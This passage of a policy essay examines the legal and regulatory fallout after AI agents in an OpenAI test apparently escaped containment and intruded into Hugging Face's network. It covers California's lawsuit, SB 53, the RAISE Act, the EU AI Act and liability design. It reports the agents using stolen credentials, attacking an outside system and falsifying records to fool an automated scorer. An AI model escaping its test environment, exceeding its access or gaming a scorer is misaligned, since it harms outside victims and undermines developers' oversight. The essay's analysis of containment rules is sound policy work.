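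Some of the best evidence on foreseeability comes from OpenAI's technical report, which describes how staff received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. The complaint is less convincing on how OpenAI found out. The state writes that OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it, but in OpenAI's published account, an alert about an attack on its own network led staff to the stolen credentials.

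California wants court orders that would change OpenAI's practices, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That penalty is trivial for OpenAI, but California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people misled, and a million people misled would bring it to $2.5 billion per defendant. Court orders could matter more than the penalty, because a judge could set conditions on tests that no existing statute regulates in detail.

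OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Scripps News reports that he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened, and said it would keep working with the attorney general. He is right that the problem extends beyond OpenAI, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed intrusions, but other companies' failures don't show that OpenAI took reasonable care. No court has ruled on the allegations, and Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, published about a week after the filing, mentions no new step in the case.

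### Rules for the largest developers

Some newer laws impose duties on developers that apply before anyone sues. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, takes a largely similar approach but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois has taken up the subject in SB 315.

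The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk, secure the model and report serious incidents. Companies can sign the accompanying Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Signatories must always assess certain risks, including cyber offence and loss of control.

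| Rule | Trigger | Internal testing | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Large developers must assess risk from internal use and send the state regular summaries | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Broadly follows SB 53 | Within 72 hours |
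| EU AI Act and Code | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Covers development of models headed for the market, but probably not a prototype that stays inside the company | Within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach |

These rules might still not have covered the Hugging Face attack. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if one incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Most of the incidents a developer must report involve death, injury or harm on that scale. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The agents falsified some records, but OpenAI could argue that they were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than the company. In Europe, the company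 could point out that it never intended to release the main model involved.

Computing thresholds are also a crude measure of skill at cyberattack. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is six times its number of active parameters times the number of tokens it learns from. For a model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives:

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24

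Such a model would fall just below the European threshold and far below California's. With a good harness, it might still be able to attack a poorly protected network. The thresholds are useful mainly because a developer can calculate a model's training compute in advance, but can measure its skill only after training.

### Executive measures and voluntary agreements

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs federal agencies to set a classified threshold for cyber capability, above which a system becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this scheme to create mandatory licensing.

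The order also tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This helps with criminals who direct an attack, but *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the order does not address how to divide responsibility when several people contributed to an agent's actions.

The order is more useful to defenders. It asks agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. These are the organisations that developers' own access schemes are most likely to leave out. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches.

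On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. KPBS describes the accord as nonbinding, but a company that breaks a public promise may still face a claim that it misled people. California is already making such a claim about OpenAI's earlier safety statements.

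The United States has also reportedly placed temporary export limits on some Anthropic and OpenAI models. Such limits can keep a model from certain foreign users, but they don't contain an agent that escapes from a test in the United States.

AI agents can cross borders more easily than investigators can. Schneier thinks that if the model that entered Hugging Face had come from a Chinese company, the result would have been an international crisis. Axios reported that in September, after Trump met President Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for communicating about AI incidents. Either government could use it to tell the other early on that an attack came from a failed test rather than a military order. How much this helped would depend on whether the developer knew what its agents were doing and whether the other government believed the message.

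### Regulating capability, access or outcome

Rules based on capability impose extra duties once a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous. Their main advantage is that a regulator can demand stronger security before anyone steals the model or an agent escapes. But a model's test score depends on how testers run it, and a strict limit on capability would also hold back defenders.

Access rules limit who can use a model or what its agents can reach, without limiting the model's skill at cyberattack. A law might, for example, require a developer to isolate high-risk tests, give agents narrow credentials and keep logs that the agents cannot alter. An auditor can check whether a large developer complies with many such rules. The rules are harder to enforce across millions of small businesses, and a criminal running an open-weight model will ignore them.

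Liability for outcomes leaves developers free to choose their own precautions and asks them to pay when those fail. This suits a field where any list of technical requirements soon goes out of date, and it doesn't restrict a defender who causes no harm. It works less well when victims can't trace an attack. Suppose that a badly contained test is certain to cause $20 million of harm, but investigators have only a 10% chance of identifying the developer. The developer's expected payment is:

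0.1 × $20 million = $2 million

A company that considered only its liability would not spend $5 million on a sandbox that prevented the harm. Courts could correct for this by awarding larger damages, but a small company might go bankrupt before paying them, and money is a poor remedy for a hospital's patients.

The best argument against strict limits is that many defenders, unlike attackers, lack alternatives. If American developers withheld their most capable models, a utility might have to search for flaws with a weaker tool while criminals downloaded a foreign open-weight model. Restrictions may also delay attackers by only a few months, given how closely open models follow the best closed ones. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki favour wide distribution and investment in resilience. In an essay quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*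 (2026), they compare this approach to making cars safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws.

Their analogy also supports rules that apply before any harm occurs, since traffic laws apply before anyone crashes. The argument about defenders concerns who gets a finished model, so it is a weak objection to rules for internal testing. A water utility loses nothing when a laboratory isolates a prototype properly. The laboratory would spend money and time following such rules, which could help a less careful competitor, but the July intrusion also took up OpenAI's time.

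A sensible law would therefore start by restricting AI systems' network access during training and testing, where the case for leaving it unrestricted is weakest. It would also require developers to report any unauthorised entry into an outside system, even if the damage was less than a billion dollars. The law could assign these duties to developers according to the capability of their models, and liability could cover harms that the rules failed to prevent. The hardest decision would be when to delay a model's release, because that depends on whether defenders or attackers would gain more from the delay.
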